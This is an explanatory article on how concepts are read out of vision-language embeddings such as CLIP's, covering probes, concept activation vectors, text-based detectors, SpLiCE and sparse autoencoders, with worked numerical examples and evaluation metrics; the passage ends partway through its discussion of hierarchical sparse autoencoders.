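# How concepts are detected in vision-language embeddings and how the detections are tested

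## What does it mean to read a concept from a vision-language embedding?

A vision-language model is a neural network that relates images to text. Some match images with captions, and others answer questions about images. The model converts each image or piece of text into an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Nobody can tell by looking at these numbers whether an image showed a dog, a smile or a striped shirt. A concept readout is a rule that takes the embedding and answers such a question. Researchers build readouts to learn what a model encodes, and sometimes to check whether it relies on the wrong features.

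### CLIP, its shared space and its tokens

Much of this work starts from OpenAI's CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and used them to train an image network and a text network together. Each network ends in a linear projection into a shared space, where CLIP scales every vector to length 1. The dot product of an image vector and a text vector is then the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

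Training works on batches of $N$ image-text pairs, with $N$ = 32,768. The model computes all $N \times N$ cosines, about a billion of them, of which only $N$ belong to true pairs. For image $x_i$ with its own text $y_i$ the loss is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(x_i \cdot y_i / T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(x_i \cdot y_j / T)}$$

and a mirrored term runs from each text to all the images. The loss falls as the true pair's cosine rises above the others. The temperature $T$ ends up at 0.01 in CLIP, so a lead of only 0.01 in cosine multiplies a caption's weight by about 2.7. Nothing in this objective mentions single concepts. "Striped" enters the embedding only so far as it helps to tell one caption from another.

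To classify a photograph, a user embeds phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and picks the phrase whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the photograph's embedding. The method needs no labelled pictures of dogs. It is a simple concept readout in which the text vector represents the concept.

Many versions of CLIP use a vision transformer as the image network. It cuts the image into small squares and gives each a vector, called a patch token. A 224-by-224-pixel image cut into 14-by-14-pixel squares yields 256 patch tokens. CLIP also uses an extra vector, the CLS token, which doesn't correspond to any square, and projects it into the shared space as the embedding of the whole image. The tokens exchange information at every layer, so by the later layers a patch token also carries information from outside its own square.

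Models that converse about images usually need the patch tokens. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built one called LLaVA by joining a CLIP image encoder to a language model through a single matrix $W$. The connection is $H = WZ$, where $Z$ holds the patch tokens and $H$ holds vectors the same size as the language model's word embeddings. They first trained $W$ alone on 595,000 captioned images, then $W$ and the language model together on 158,000 generated conversations, descriptions and reasoning exercises, keeping the image encoder frozen throughout. Many later open models use the same design with a more elaborate connector. In such models, a concept can be read from the CLS token, the patch tokens, or the layers of the language model. A text vector for "dog" suits the CLS embedding because CLIP's loss compared CLS embeddings, and never individual patch tokens,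 with text embeddings.

CLIP places image and text vectors in the same space, but Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Mind the Gap* that the two kinds occupy completely separate regions. They called this separation the modality gap and defined it as the mean image vector minus the mean text vector. In CLIP, this difference has length 0.82, which is large on a sphere of radius 1. The gap exists before any training, and contrastive training preserves it. Sharma and Saxena (2026) found in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* that 94.4 to 99.9 per cent of the squared distance between the means lies along one direction, both in CLIP and in Google's similar SigLIP models.

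### Concepts as directions

Researchers usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the embedding space. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write a vector that represents several features as the sum $a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + \dots$, where each $w$ is the fixed direction of one feature and each $a$ is that feature's strength. The dot product of the vector with a feature's direction then gives roughly how strongly that feature is present.

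This is the linear representation hypothesis, and its strongest form is false. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list counterexamples from language models, including days of the week arranged in a circle. The weak form, that some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute, because any feature that turns out not to be a direction can be counted as an exception. They conclude that the claim is testable only when it specifies a model, a location in that model, a feature and a dataset.

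Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, ran such tests on 46 image encoders and ten changes of concept, such as two to three or clean to dirty. For two to three, they matched pictures of two with the most similar pictures of three, subtracted the embeddings and checked whether the differences pointed the same way. Within one kind of picture, such as handwritten digits, the differences agreed better than chance in 99.1 per cent of tests. When they took the direction from one kind of picture and tried it on another, such as from digits to raised fingers, the figure dropped to 52.2 per cent. CLIP-type models did better than models trained on class labels. In the CLIP model they show in detail, the direction from two to three did better than chance for every combination of picture types.

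A better-than-chance result can still be weak, though. In that same CLIP model, the average cosines were 0.51 to 0.74 within one kind of picture but only 0.08 to 0.29 between kinds, so a vector for "three" learned from digits aligns only weakly with pictures of three fingers.

There is no reason to expect each concept to have its own coordinate in CLIP's final embedding, because applying the same rotation to all image and text vectors leaves every cosine unchanged while turning each coordinate into a mixture of the old ones. In a network's hidden layers, activation functions act on each neuron separately, so this argument does not apply there. Some of these neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

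The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network encodes more features than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. Most concepts are absent from most images, so the overlap between directions seldom does much harm. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were rare enough, the network arranged their directions as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 gives each of its two neighbours a score of 0.31 even if both are absent. This interference is one reason why a score above zero is not enough to count as a detection.

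It is less certain how far the toy result applies to large networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that polysemantic neurons do not alone prove superposition. With or without superposition, single neurons are a poor place to look for concepts, so researchers look for directions instead. To find them, they use labelled examples or sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rebuild an embedding from a few active units out of a large dictionary.

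### The four parts of a readout

The **unit** is whatever gives an embedding its score for one candidate concept. It may be a linear probe (a linear classifier trained on frozen embeddings), one entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, or the text vector for a word such as "dog". The **name** is the concept people take the unit to stand for. **Aggregation** combines the scores of many tokens into one score for the image, for example by taking their mean or maximum. The **detection threshold** is the lowest score at which the concept counts as present.

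Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, give the parts a compact notation. Let $v_c$ be the concept vector for concept $c$, let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be the tokens of image $x$, and let $G$ be the aggregation. The activation score of a token is $s_c(z) = z \cdot v_c$, and the readout declares $c$ present in $x$ if

$$G\big(s_c(z_1), \dots, s_c(z_n)\big) \ge \tau_c$$

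where $\tau_c$ is the threshold. A readout on the CLS token has only one score and needs no aggregation. The name enters the formula only as the subscript $c$. Rename the "dog" unit "lawn" and every number stays the same, so the arithmetic can never show that a name is right.

Suppose an embedding is $z = (0.8, 0.1, 0.5)$ and the concept vector for "dog" is $v = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$. The score is $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.88$, so a readout with a threshold of 0.7 detects a dog. Now suppose that $z$ is the embedding of one of four patches, and that the other three, all background, score 0.22 each. With the same unit, name and threshold, the readout detects a dog if it uses the maximum score, 0.88, but not if it uses the mean, 0.385.

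Testing a readout requires comparing its output with labels. Suppose 20 of 100 images show a dog, and the readout detects a dog in 18 images, 15 of them correctly. It has made 3 false detections and missed 5 of the images that show a dog.

- Precision, the share of detections that are right, is 15/18 = 0.83.
- Recall, the share of dogs found, is 15/20 = 0.75.
- F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is $2 \times 0.83 \times 0.75 / (0.83 + 0.75)$ = 0.79.

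Accuracy would be 92 per cent, which makes the readout seem better than it is, because a rule that never reports a dog is 80 per cent accurate on the same images. That rule's F1 is 0, because it finds no dogs. But F1 depends on the base rate, the share of images in which the concept is present. If the same 20 dogs were among 1,000 images and the false alarm rate stayed at 3 in every 80 images without a dog, the readout would raise about 37 false alarms. Its precision would fall to 0.29 and its F1 to 0.42, even though the model and the readout's rule were unchanged.

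### Four claims behind "the model sees a dog"

The claim that a model "sees a dog" can mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

The simplest interpretation of a high score for "dog" is that a dog is in the picture. Whether one is there is a fact about the photograph, though in practice researchers rely on annotators' labels. A high score does not guarantee that the concept is present. Goldberg and colleagues show a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, with scores from Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a vision-language model from Meta. The units for "animal" and "person" both score high on the reflection, although there is no person in the picture.

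Another claim is that a classifier, usually a linear one, can decode "dog" from the embedding, meaning that it recovers the label across a set of images with less than a stated error. It may combine many units, none of which represents dogs by itself.

The claim that a *particular* unit represents dogs is stronger, and a good F1 does not establish it. Suppose every dog in the 100 images is on grass and no other image contains grass. A unit that represents grass would then detect dogs perfectly, and counting hits and misses on those images could not reveal the mistake. Revealing it would require an image of grass without a dog, or of a dog somewhere without grass, such as on a carpet.

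The last claim is that the model uses the concept to produce its output. Lee and colleagues treat this as logically separate from decoding, and would test it by changing the representation and checking whether the output changes to match. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of false alarms about hazards on construction sites, tests the two separately. It uses linear probes to test whether "worker" and "excavator" can be decoded from the layers of Qwen2.5-VL, and interventions to test whether the model uses them.

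Probes and interventions can disagree in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the tokens on the objects changed the prediction, although probes could recover little about the count. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from those tokens, but replacing them no longer affected the prediction.

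### Whether and where

All the counts above concern detection, which means deciding whether a concept is anywhere in the image. Localisation means finding where it is, and is tested by comparing a map of patch scores with a region that annotators have outlined. A method that does well at one may do poorly at the other. In the photograph with the mirror, a few patches score very high, which is enough to detect the car, but many patches on the car score no higher than the background, so a map of the scores would miss much of it. The highest score can also fall outside the object. A readout that takes the maximum gets full credit for detecting a dog even if the highest-scoring patch lies on the leash.

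The patches that matter for the model's answer may not be the ones that show the object. In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) used causal tracing, which intervenes on a model's internal vectors to test which ones an answer depends on. They found that highly influential image tokens often lay outside the object's region. Because tokens exchange information at every layer, a patch token's position in the grid is only a rough guide to what information it holds.

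## How is a detector built when the concept is known in advance?

When researchers know which concept they want, such as "striped", they can compute its concept vector from example images or take it from CLIP's text encoder. They can also fit a whole dictionary of words to each image at once. These methods need very different amounts of labelling and fail in different ways.

### From labelled examples

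The simplest recipe uses one set of images that show the concept and another set that don't. Average the embeddings in each set and subtract:

$$v_c = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

When the threshold is halfway between the two averages, the readout assigns each image to the nearer average. Some researchers subtract the mean of all the images, $\mu_{all}$, instead of $\mu_-$. This shortens the vector without changing its direction, because $\mu_+ - \mu_{all} = (1-\pi)(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$, where $\pi$ is the share of images that show the concept.

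The other standard method trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. Logistic regression, a common choice, looks for weights $w$ and an offset $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-t_i (w \cdot z_i + b)}\right)$$

where $t_i$ is 1 for an image with the concept and −1 for an image without it. The weight vector $w$ is perpendicular to the boundary between the sets and serves as the concept vector. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, named it a concept activation vector, or CAV. Their work predates CLIP and deals with ordinary image classifiers. For some concepts they used only 30 images from a search engine.

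Kim and colleagues usually used random photographs as negative examples. Any two sets of images yield a vector, even if it is meaningless, so they trained each concept activation vector (CAV) many times, typically 500, against fresh random photographs. They rejected a concept if its measured effect on the classifier was inconsistent across these runs.

The negative examples also determine what the vector represents. Pictures of stripes may contain more cloth and less sky than random photographs, and the vector can pick up those differences too. For finer distinctions, the team trained a vector to separate stripes from dots and meshes. This removes much of what the textures have in common, but the resulting vector is only useful for telling those textures apart. The positive examples can also introduce unintended features. When the team ranked pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top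 three were pinstripes, perhaps because the CEOs in the examples wore suits.

Even with perfect examples, the two methods can give different vectors. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, and striped images average (1, 0) while the others average (−1, 0). Both coordinates also carry noise with variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. The difference of means points along (1, 0), the direction of the concept. The best linear separator points along (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees away. The second coordinate holds no information about stripes on its own, but because its noise is correlated with the noise in the first, subtracting some of it cancels part of the noise in the score. If the noise is Gaussian and both kinds of image are equally common, the separator misclassifies 5 per cent of images and the difference of means misclassifies 16 per cent.

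The separator therefore detects the concept better here, but its weights match the concept's direction less closely. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) shows the same misalignment in a similar toy experiment, where rescaling the data alone can also turn a classifier's weights away from the concept. Its alternative, the pattern-CAV, stays aligned with the concept and, when there are two labels, has the same direction as the difference of means. With few examples, classifier weights also vary with the random seed and the strength of the penalty on large weights.

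The choice of direction matters most when someone wants to change an embedding rather than read it. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) computed colour vectors in three models, replaced one colour's component with another's, and asked each model to name the colour. With vectors made from means, the models named the new colour in 85 to 96 per cent of attempts. With vectors from trained probes, they did so in 4, 61 and 4 per cent. Some of this gap may come from the training pictures, which showed several shapes for the probes but only one for the means. The experiment also tested steering rather than detection, so the probes may still detect colours well.

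### From the concept's name

The phrase embeddings that CLIP uses for zero-shot classification, which means classifying photographs without labelled examples, can also serve as $v_c$. Users often average the embeddings of several phrasings, such as "a photo of a striped object" and "a picture of something striped", so that the result depends less on any one wording.

The cosine between this vector and an image embedding isn't a probability. CLIP's training only compares pairs with one another. Adding 0.1 to every cosine in a batch would leave the loss unchanged, so a cosine of 0.25 has no fixed meaning. A softmax turns cosines into numbers that sum to 1, but those numbers depend on the list of alternatives. If an image has a cosine of 0.27 with "dog" and 0.25 with "cat", "dog" gets 88 per cent at CLIP's temperature of 0.01. Adding "puppy" to the list, with a cosine of 0.28, lowers "dog" to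 26 per cent.

Nor are raw cosines comparable between concepts. Let $t_c$ be the text vector, $z$ the image embedding and $\mu_{img}$ the mean of many image embeddings. Then

$$t_c \cdot z = t_c \cdot \mu_{img} + t_c \cdot (z - \mu_{img})$$

The term $t_c \cdot \mu_{img}$ is the same for every image but differs from word to word. It measures how close the word is to images in general. A generic word like "picture" could outscore "striped" on a photograph of a zebra because of this term alone.

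Centring removes the offset. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) subtract the mean image embedding from every image embedding and the mean word embedding from every word embedding, then rescale the results to length 1. In COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, pairs of images had an average cosine of about 0.3 before centring and zero afterwards. Centring also closes the modality gap, at least between the image and word means. But scores for one word may still vary more across images than scores for another, so each concept still needs its own threshold.

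Another correction is to contrast two prompts, which makes the score $z \cdot (t_a - t_b)$. For example, $t_a$ might come from "a photo of a smiling person" and $t_b$ from "a photo of a frowning person". The subtraction cancels whatever the prompts share, such as the photo and the person. The score only compares the two descriptions, so it can favor one even when neither fits the image.

The contrast is hard to choose. Bhalla and colleagues compared the embeddings of words with those of the same words preceded by "not" and found an average cosine of 0.87, or 0.61 after centring. Subtracting "not smiling" from "smiling" therefore removes most of the vector, and what remains may have more to do with the word "not" than with faces. Antonyms had an average cosine of 0.72, or 0.14 after centring, so their centred CLIP vectors point in roughly unrelated directions rather than opposite ones. These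 figures cover only text vectors, so they are indirect evidence of how well such contrasts detect concepts in images.

### Text vectors for models without a text encoder

Many vision models never saw any text in training. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, found a cheap way to use text vectors with them. They passed ImageNet's training images through both CLIP and the other model, $f$, and fitted a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ to minimise the average of

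$$\| W^\top f(x) + b - f_{CLIP}(x) \|^2$$

Once an embedding from another model is mapped into CLIP's space, its cosine with a text vector works as a detector. Fitting the map requires no labels, and the same map works for every concept. Mapping from CLIP's space into the other model's worked less well. The team suspects this is because CLIP's space has fewer dimensions than most of the others.

*Text2Concept*, a shorter paper by Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, tests such detectors against human labels for 28 attributes in the RIVAL10 image collection, using embeddings from a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet. The scores reached an AUROC of 0.8, which means that an image with the attribute outscored an image without it about 80 per cent of the time. That is useful but far from reliable. A yes-or-no detector also needs a threshold, and a poorly chosen one can cause errors that AUROC does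 not measure.

### From a vocabulary: SpLiCE

A cosine scores each word on its own. SpLiCE looks instead for a few words whose vectors add up to the image's embedding. Bhalla and colleagues took their vocabulary from the captions of LAION-400M, a large collection of images from the web. They kept the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases, after pruning entries so that no two had a cosine above 0.9. If the columns of $C$ are the centred word vectors and $z$ is the centred image embedding, SpLiCE finds the weights $w$ that solve

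$$\min_{w \ge 0} \; \|Cw - z\|^2 + 2\lambda \|w\|_1$$

Here $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the weights. The squared term is smaller when the match is closer, and the penalty makes most weights exactly zero. The weights can't be negative because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning.

For most experiments the team used a standard solver that updates one word at a time. Each update has three steps:

1. Subtract from $z$ what the other words already account for, and take the dot product of the remainder with this word's vector.
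2. Subtract $\lambda$.
3. Make the result the word's new weight, or zero if it is negative.

The solver goes through the vocabulary repeatedly until the weights converge. Adding the image mean back to $Cw$ and rescaling the result to length 1 then gives an embedding that can replace the original.

For example, a vocabulary might have three words, with $\lambda$ = 0.2. "Dog" and "puppy" have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, and "grass" is at right angles to both. An image has dot products of 0.60 with "dog", 0.50 with "puppy" and 0.40 with "grass". "Dog" gets a weight of 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. This accounts for 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32 of the dot product with "puppy", which leaves 0.18. Because 0.18 is less than $\lambda$, "puppy" gets a weight of zero. "Grass" is at right angles to "dog", so its weight is 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20. The decomposition is 0.40 "dog" plus 0.20 "grass", even though the image has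 a higher dot product with "puppy" than with "grass".

Correlated words can lower each other's weights because they account for the same part of the embedding, and the penalty discourages counting that part twice. If the scores for "dog" and "puppy" were swapped, "puppy" would get a weight of 0.40 and "dog" would get zero. If both scores were 0.55, each word would get a weight of 0.19, whereas either alone would get 0.35. A zero weight for "dog" is therefore poor evidence that there is no dog.

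A positive weight also doesn't guarantee that the concept is present. For ImageNet's curly-coated retrievers, the words with the largest weights included "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". Together, these words describe a black retriever with curly fur very well, but someone who treated each weight as a detection would wrongly report a poodle.

*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies a similar non-negative decomposition to singular vectors, which are directions extracted from CLIP's weights rather than from images. It adds a term with the opposite effect, a bonus for words related to those already chosen. The resulting word lists are more coherent but somewhat repetitive.

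With $\lambda$ around 0.2 to 0.3, SpLiCE typically used 5 to 20 words per image. With 20 to 35 words, zero-shot accuracy stayed at 0.96 on STL10 but fell from 0.67 to 0.66 on SUN397, from 0.90 to 0.86 on Caltech101, and from 0.92 to 0.83 on VOC 2007. The rebuilt embeddings were often no closer to the originals than embeddings built from random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues think the missing part is mostly "noise" unrelated to meaning. But accuracy on ImageNet rose considerably when they added the class names to the vocabulary, so SpLiCE also loses some information that matters for classification.

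SpLiCE compares less favourably with CLIP in later tests on finer classes. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) reports ImageNet accuracy of 61.9 per cent for CLIP and 42.9 per cent for SpLiCE.

Part of the trouble may be that centring matches only the averages of the image and text embeddings. *SCoCCA* (Gordon, Levi and Gilboa, 2026) first applies canonical correlation analysis, which rescales both spaces and finds the directions along which matching images and texts correlate most. It then solves the same kind of sparse problem as SpLiCE, but with these directions instead of words and with negative weights allowed. To name the directions, it matches each one to the mean embedding of an ImageNet class, which again requires labelled images.

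### Explaining CLIP's choice of class

A related line of work breaks CLIP's preference for a class into contributions from concepts. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, call their method EZPC. It learns a matrix $A$ with one column per concept and uses it to project both the image embedding $v$ and the embedding $t_k$ of a class name. The score for class $k$ is

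$$\sum_j (vA)_j \, (t_k A)_j$$

so each concept $j$ contributes one term. Training starts with the text vectors of the concepts as the columns of $A$. One loss keeps the columns near those vectors, and another pulls the class scores towards CLIP's own.

Both losses are necessary. According to the supplement to *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, untrained text vectors were 1.3 per cent accurate on the training classes and zero per cent accurate on the rest. These vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.69 with one another, so they mostly measured the same thing. Giving far more weight to the loss that matches CLIP's scores improved accuracy but brought unrelated concepts into the explanations.

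EZPC's accuracy is much closer to CLIP's than SpLiCE's is. On a dataset of 200 bird species, the harmonic mean of accuracy on training classes and new classes was 0.474 for CLIP, 0.465 for EZPC and 0.070 for SpLiCE. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the figures were 0.530, 0.481 and 0.300. EZPC took 5.9 milliseconds per image and SpLiCE took 339. Ozdemir and colleagues timed SpLiCE's decomposition step at only 4.5 milliseconds, so that step doesn't explain most of the gap.

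EZPC's explanations can include concepts that are not in the image. For a picture of the sea, the explanation included a hammock and a paddleboard, neither of which was visible. The class name enters every term, so a concept associated with the word "sea" gets a higher score on any picture that EZPC classifies as sea. A concept detector should therefore use only the image's part, $(vA)_j$.

The supplement also reports that deleting the ten largest terms changed the predicted class in 16.9 per cent of cases, while deleting ten random terms changed it in 1.4 per cent. This shows that the largest terms matter to EZPC's sum, which is nearly true by construction, but not that CLIP itself relies on those concepts.

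Peirone and colleagues propose another successor, GRACE, partly because the synonyms in a large vocabulary tend to make all the cosines positive. A small network multiplies each cosine by a number between 0 and 1, and a softmax turns the results into weights. Training preserves the similarities between images rather than reproducing each embedding exactly. The team writes that GRACE consistently beats EXPLAIN-R, which gets its concepts from a captioning model, but GRACE's ImageNet accuracy is lower, at 48.0 per cent against 50.8. It does reproduce CLIP's own predictions better, at 60.2 per cent against 50.2. It also makes a familiar kind of mistake, with "tokyo" as the strongest concept for rickshaws. Because softmax weights always sum to 1, GRACE gives weight to some concepts even when nothing in its vocabulary fits.

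### Choosing between the routes

| Route | Labels for a new concept | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Images with and without it | Collecting the images | Picks up whatever accompanies the concept in the examples |
| Linear separator | Images with and without it | Collecting the images, one fit per concept | Same, plus drift away from the concept's direction |
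| Text cosine | None, except to set a threshold | One text embedding | Offsets between words, weak response to "not" |
| Text2Concept | None, except to set a threshold | One linear map per vision model | CLIP's errors plus those of the map |
| SpLiCE | None | One optimisation per image | Gives a present concept zero weight because a similar word took it |
| EZPC | None | Training one matrix | Names concepts that suit the class but are not in the image |

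For a single important concept, a few dozen images are usually worth labelling, especially if the negatives include images likely to be mistaken for the concept. Building detectors from text is more attractive when there are thousands of concepts, too many to label. It also depends on the concept having a short name that appears often in CLIP's training captions with the intended meaning.

### When CLIP supplies the labels

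Some researchers use CLIP instead of labelling images by hand. In *CE-FAM*, Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025) attached a side branch to an image classifier and trained the branch to reproduce CLIP's image embeddings. They could then use CLIP's text vectors to score concepts in the branch's output.

Random mistakes in such labels do little harm to a difference of means. If a share $\epsilon$ of the supposed positives and a share $\delta$ of the supposed negatives are wrong, and the wrong ones are typical of their true class, the vector becomes $(1 - \epsilon - \delta)(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$, which is shorter but points the same way. But CLIP's mistakes are unlikely to be random. If it tends to label empty lawns as "dog", the positive set contains too many lawns, and the vector tilts towards grass no matter how many images are labelled this way.

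Testing a detector against CLIP's labels would hide the errors in those labels. If CLIP's labels have an F1 of 0.8 against human judgement, a detector that copied them perfectly would score 1.0 against CLIP but only 0.8 against people. The test is even less informative for a linear probe on CLIP's own embeddings. If the label is "present" whenever $z \cdot t_c \ge \tau$, it is a linear threshold on the embedding, and a probe with enough data will recover the text vector. Its near-perfect accuracy would not be evidence that the concept is in the picture.

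Human labels on the test images are enough to avoid checking CLIP against itself, even if CLIP supplied everything else. Kuroki and Yamasaki compared their concept maps with regions outlined by people. For a ResNet-50, an average of 15.4 per cent of a map's activation fell inside the right region, against 14.6 per cent for CLIP-Dissect, an older method that pairs words with single channels of the classifier. This comparison tests location, but doesn't measure how often CLIP's labels were right about whether the concept was present.

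## How are concept units learned without labels?

Every detector in the previous section started from a chosen concept, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need one. Researchers train it on a large collection of embeddings without labels or captions, then look at what each of its thousands of units responds to.

SpLiCE rebuilds an embedding as a weighted sum of a few word vectors, using a search to find the weights. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also rebuilds the embedding from a few vectors, but it learns the vectors during training and computes their weights with one matrix multiplication.

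### From embedding to units and back

Let $z$ be an embedding with $d$ numbers, and let the SAE have $m$ units. The encoder computes one number per unit, an activation function $\sigma$ sets most of these numbers to zero, and the decoder rebuilds the embedding from what is left:

$$\pi = W_{enc}(z - b) + b_{enc}, \qquad f = \sigma(\pi), \qquad \hat z = W_{dec} f + b$$

The vector $b$ plays much the same role as the mean that SpLiCE subtracts. The entries of $f$ are the activation scores. Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to minimise

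$$\|z - \hat z\|^2 + \lambda S(f)$$

where $S$ penalises descriptions that use many units. The ratio $m/d$ is the expansion factor. For a CLIP embedding of 768 numbers, a factor of 8 gives 6,144 units.

Training has to encourage sparsity. Otherwise, an SAE with 1,536 units could assign two units to each of the 768 coordinates, one for positive values and one for negative values. It would rebuild every embedding perfectly, but its units would be just as hard to interpret as the original coordinates.

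Each unit has two vectors. Its row in the encoder determines its score, and its column in the decoder is what it adds to the rebuilt embedding. Researchers usually take the decoder column as the concept vector. The encoder row can point in a different direction because it must also correct for overlap with other concepts, much as a linear separator can differ from a difference of means.

### Which units may be non-zero

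The simplest design uses ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone, together with an L1 penalty, the sum of the activations. The penalty removes weak units, but it also lowers the activations of units that should be active. Suppose a single unit with activation $f$ and a decoder vector of length 1 accounts for a concept of true strength $a$. Training minimises $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. The activation is therefore too low by $\lambda/2$ however strong the concept is, an error known as shrinkage. Halving all activations and doubling the decoder vectors would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so training usually keeps the decoder vectors at length 1.

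Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, point out that an absent concept tends to get a low value from the encoder, but not always a negative one. ReLU lets the small positive values through. Lowering the unit's offset would block them, but it would also subtract the same amount from every genuine activation. Their alternative, JumpReLU, gives each unit its own learned threshold $\theta_i$:

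$$f_i = \pi_i \ \text{ if } \pi_i > \theta_i, \quad \text{otherwise } 0$$

Values above the threshold pass unchanged. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the number of active units, regardless of how strongly they activate. A small shift in a threshold usually doesn't change this count, so ordinary training has no gradient for adjusting the threshold. Training instead uses an estimate of how the *average* loss would change, based on the encoder values in a narrow window around the threshold. The threshold settles where dropping a borderline activation would raise the squared error by $\lambda$ on average. It therefore marks where a unit improves the reconstruction enough to offset the penalty, which may not be where the concept starts to appear in the picture.

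TopK keeps the $k$ largest values for each embedding and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. This makes the number of active units easy to control, but the number is the same for an image of a clear sky as for one of a crowded market. Units that never reach the top $k$ also receive no gradient, so they stay inactive and are called dead. A common remedy is to add a small loss that trains dead units to reconstruct what the active units missed.

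Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxed the fixed number of active units by applying the limit to a whole batch. In a batch of $n$ embeddings, training keeps the $n \times k$ largest values, however they are spread across the embeddings. On language-model tokens, one such SAE used between one and more than 80 units per token. A single image can't be ranked against a batch, so after training the SAE uses a fixed threshold, which is the smallest surviving value averaged over many batches. All units share this threshold. JumpReLU can set a separate threshold for each unit, but its users have to use trial and error to find the $\lambda$ that gives the sparsity they want.

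### A five-unit example

In this example, five units respond to dogs, grass, leashes, cats and cars, and their decoder vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. The photograph shows a dog on a leash on a lawn. Its embedding minus $b$ is exactly 0.90 times the "dog" vector plus 0.50 times the "grass" vector plus 0.35 times the "leash" vector. The encoder computes these three coefficients correctly but also assigns 0.10 to "cat" and −0.20 to "car".

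| Unit | Encoder value | ReLU | TopK, $k$ = 2 | JumpReLU threshold | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Grass | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Leash | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Cat | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Car | −0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

ReLU leaves a small false activation for the cat, which gives a squared error of 0.01. Lowering every offset by 0.10 would remove it, but would also lower the scores for the dog, the grass and the leash by 0.10 each, raising the error to 0.03. The sum of the activations would drop from 1.85 to 1.45, so training with an L1 penalty would still give a lower total loss after this change whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.05. TopK removes the leash, which gives an error of 0.12. JumpReLU makes no error here because its thresholds happen to suit the picture, but a threshold of 0.60 for grass would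 have removed the grass.

A photograph of empty sky might give encoder values of 0.05, 0.08, −0.10, 0.02 and −0.30. TopK would still keep two units, "grass" and "dog", though the picture shows neither. If both photographs were in one training batch, BatchTopK with $k$ = 2 would keep the four largest values overall. All four belong to the dog photograph, including the 0.10 for "cat", so BatchTopK would keep none from the sky photograph.

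### Two designs called Matryoshka

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the loss rather than the activation function. They put the units in a fixed order, choose several dictionary sizes, and require the first $m_1$ units to rebuild the embedding on their own, then the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full dictionary:

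$$\sum_{j} \left\| z - \left(W_{dec}^{1:m_j} f_{1:m_j} + b\right) \right\|^2$$

Here $1{:}m_j$ means the first $m_j$ units. Early units appear in every term, so they have to be useful for many inputs, while later ones can specialise. This design works with any of the activation functions above. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) combines it with BatchTopK on CLIP, allowing an average of 20 active units per embedding. Its nested dictionaries contain 6.25, 18.75, 43.75 and 100 per cent of the units.

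Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, use the same name for a different design. They nest the number of *active* units. For each embedding they rebuild $z$ from the $k_1$ strongest units, then from the $k_2$ strongest, up to all of them, and add up the errors with weights $\alpha_i$:

$$\sum_i \alpha_i \|z - \hat z_i\|^2$$

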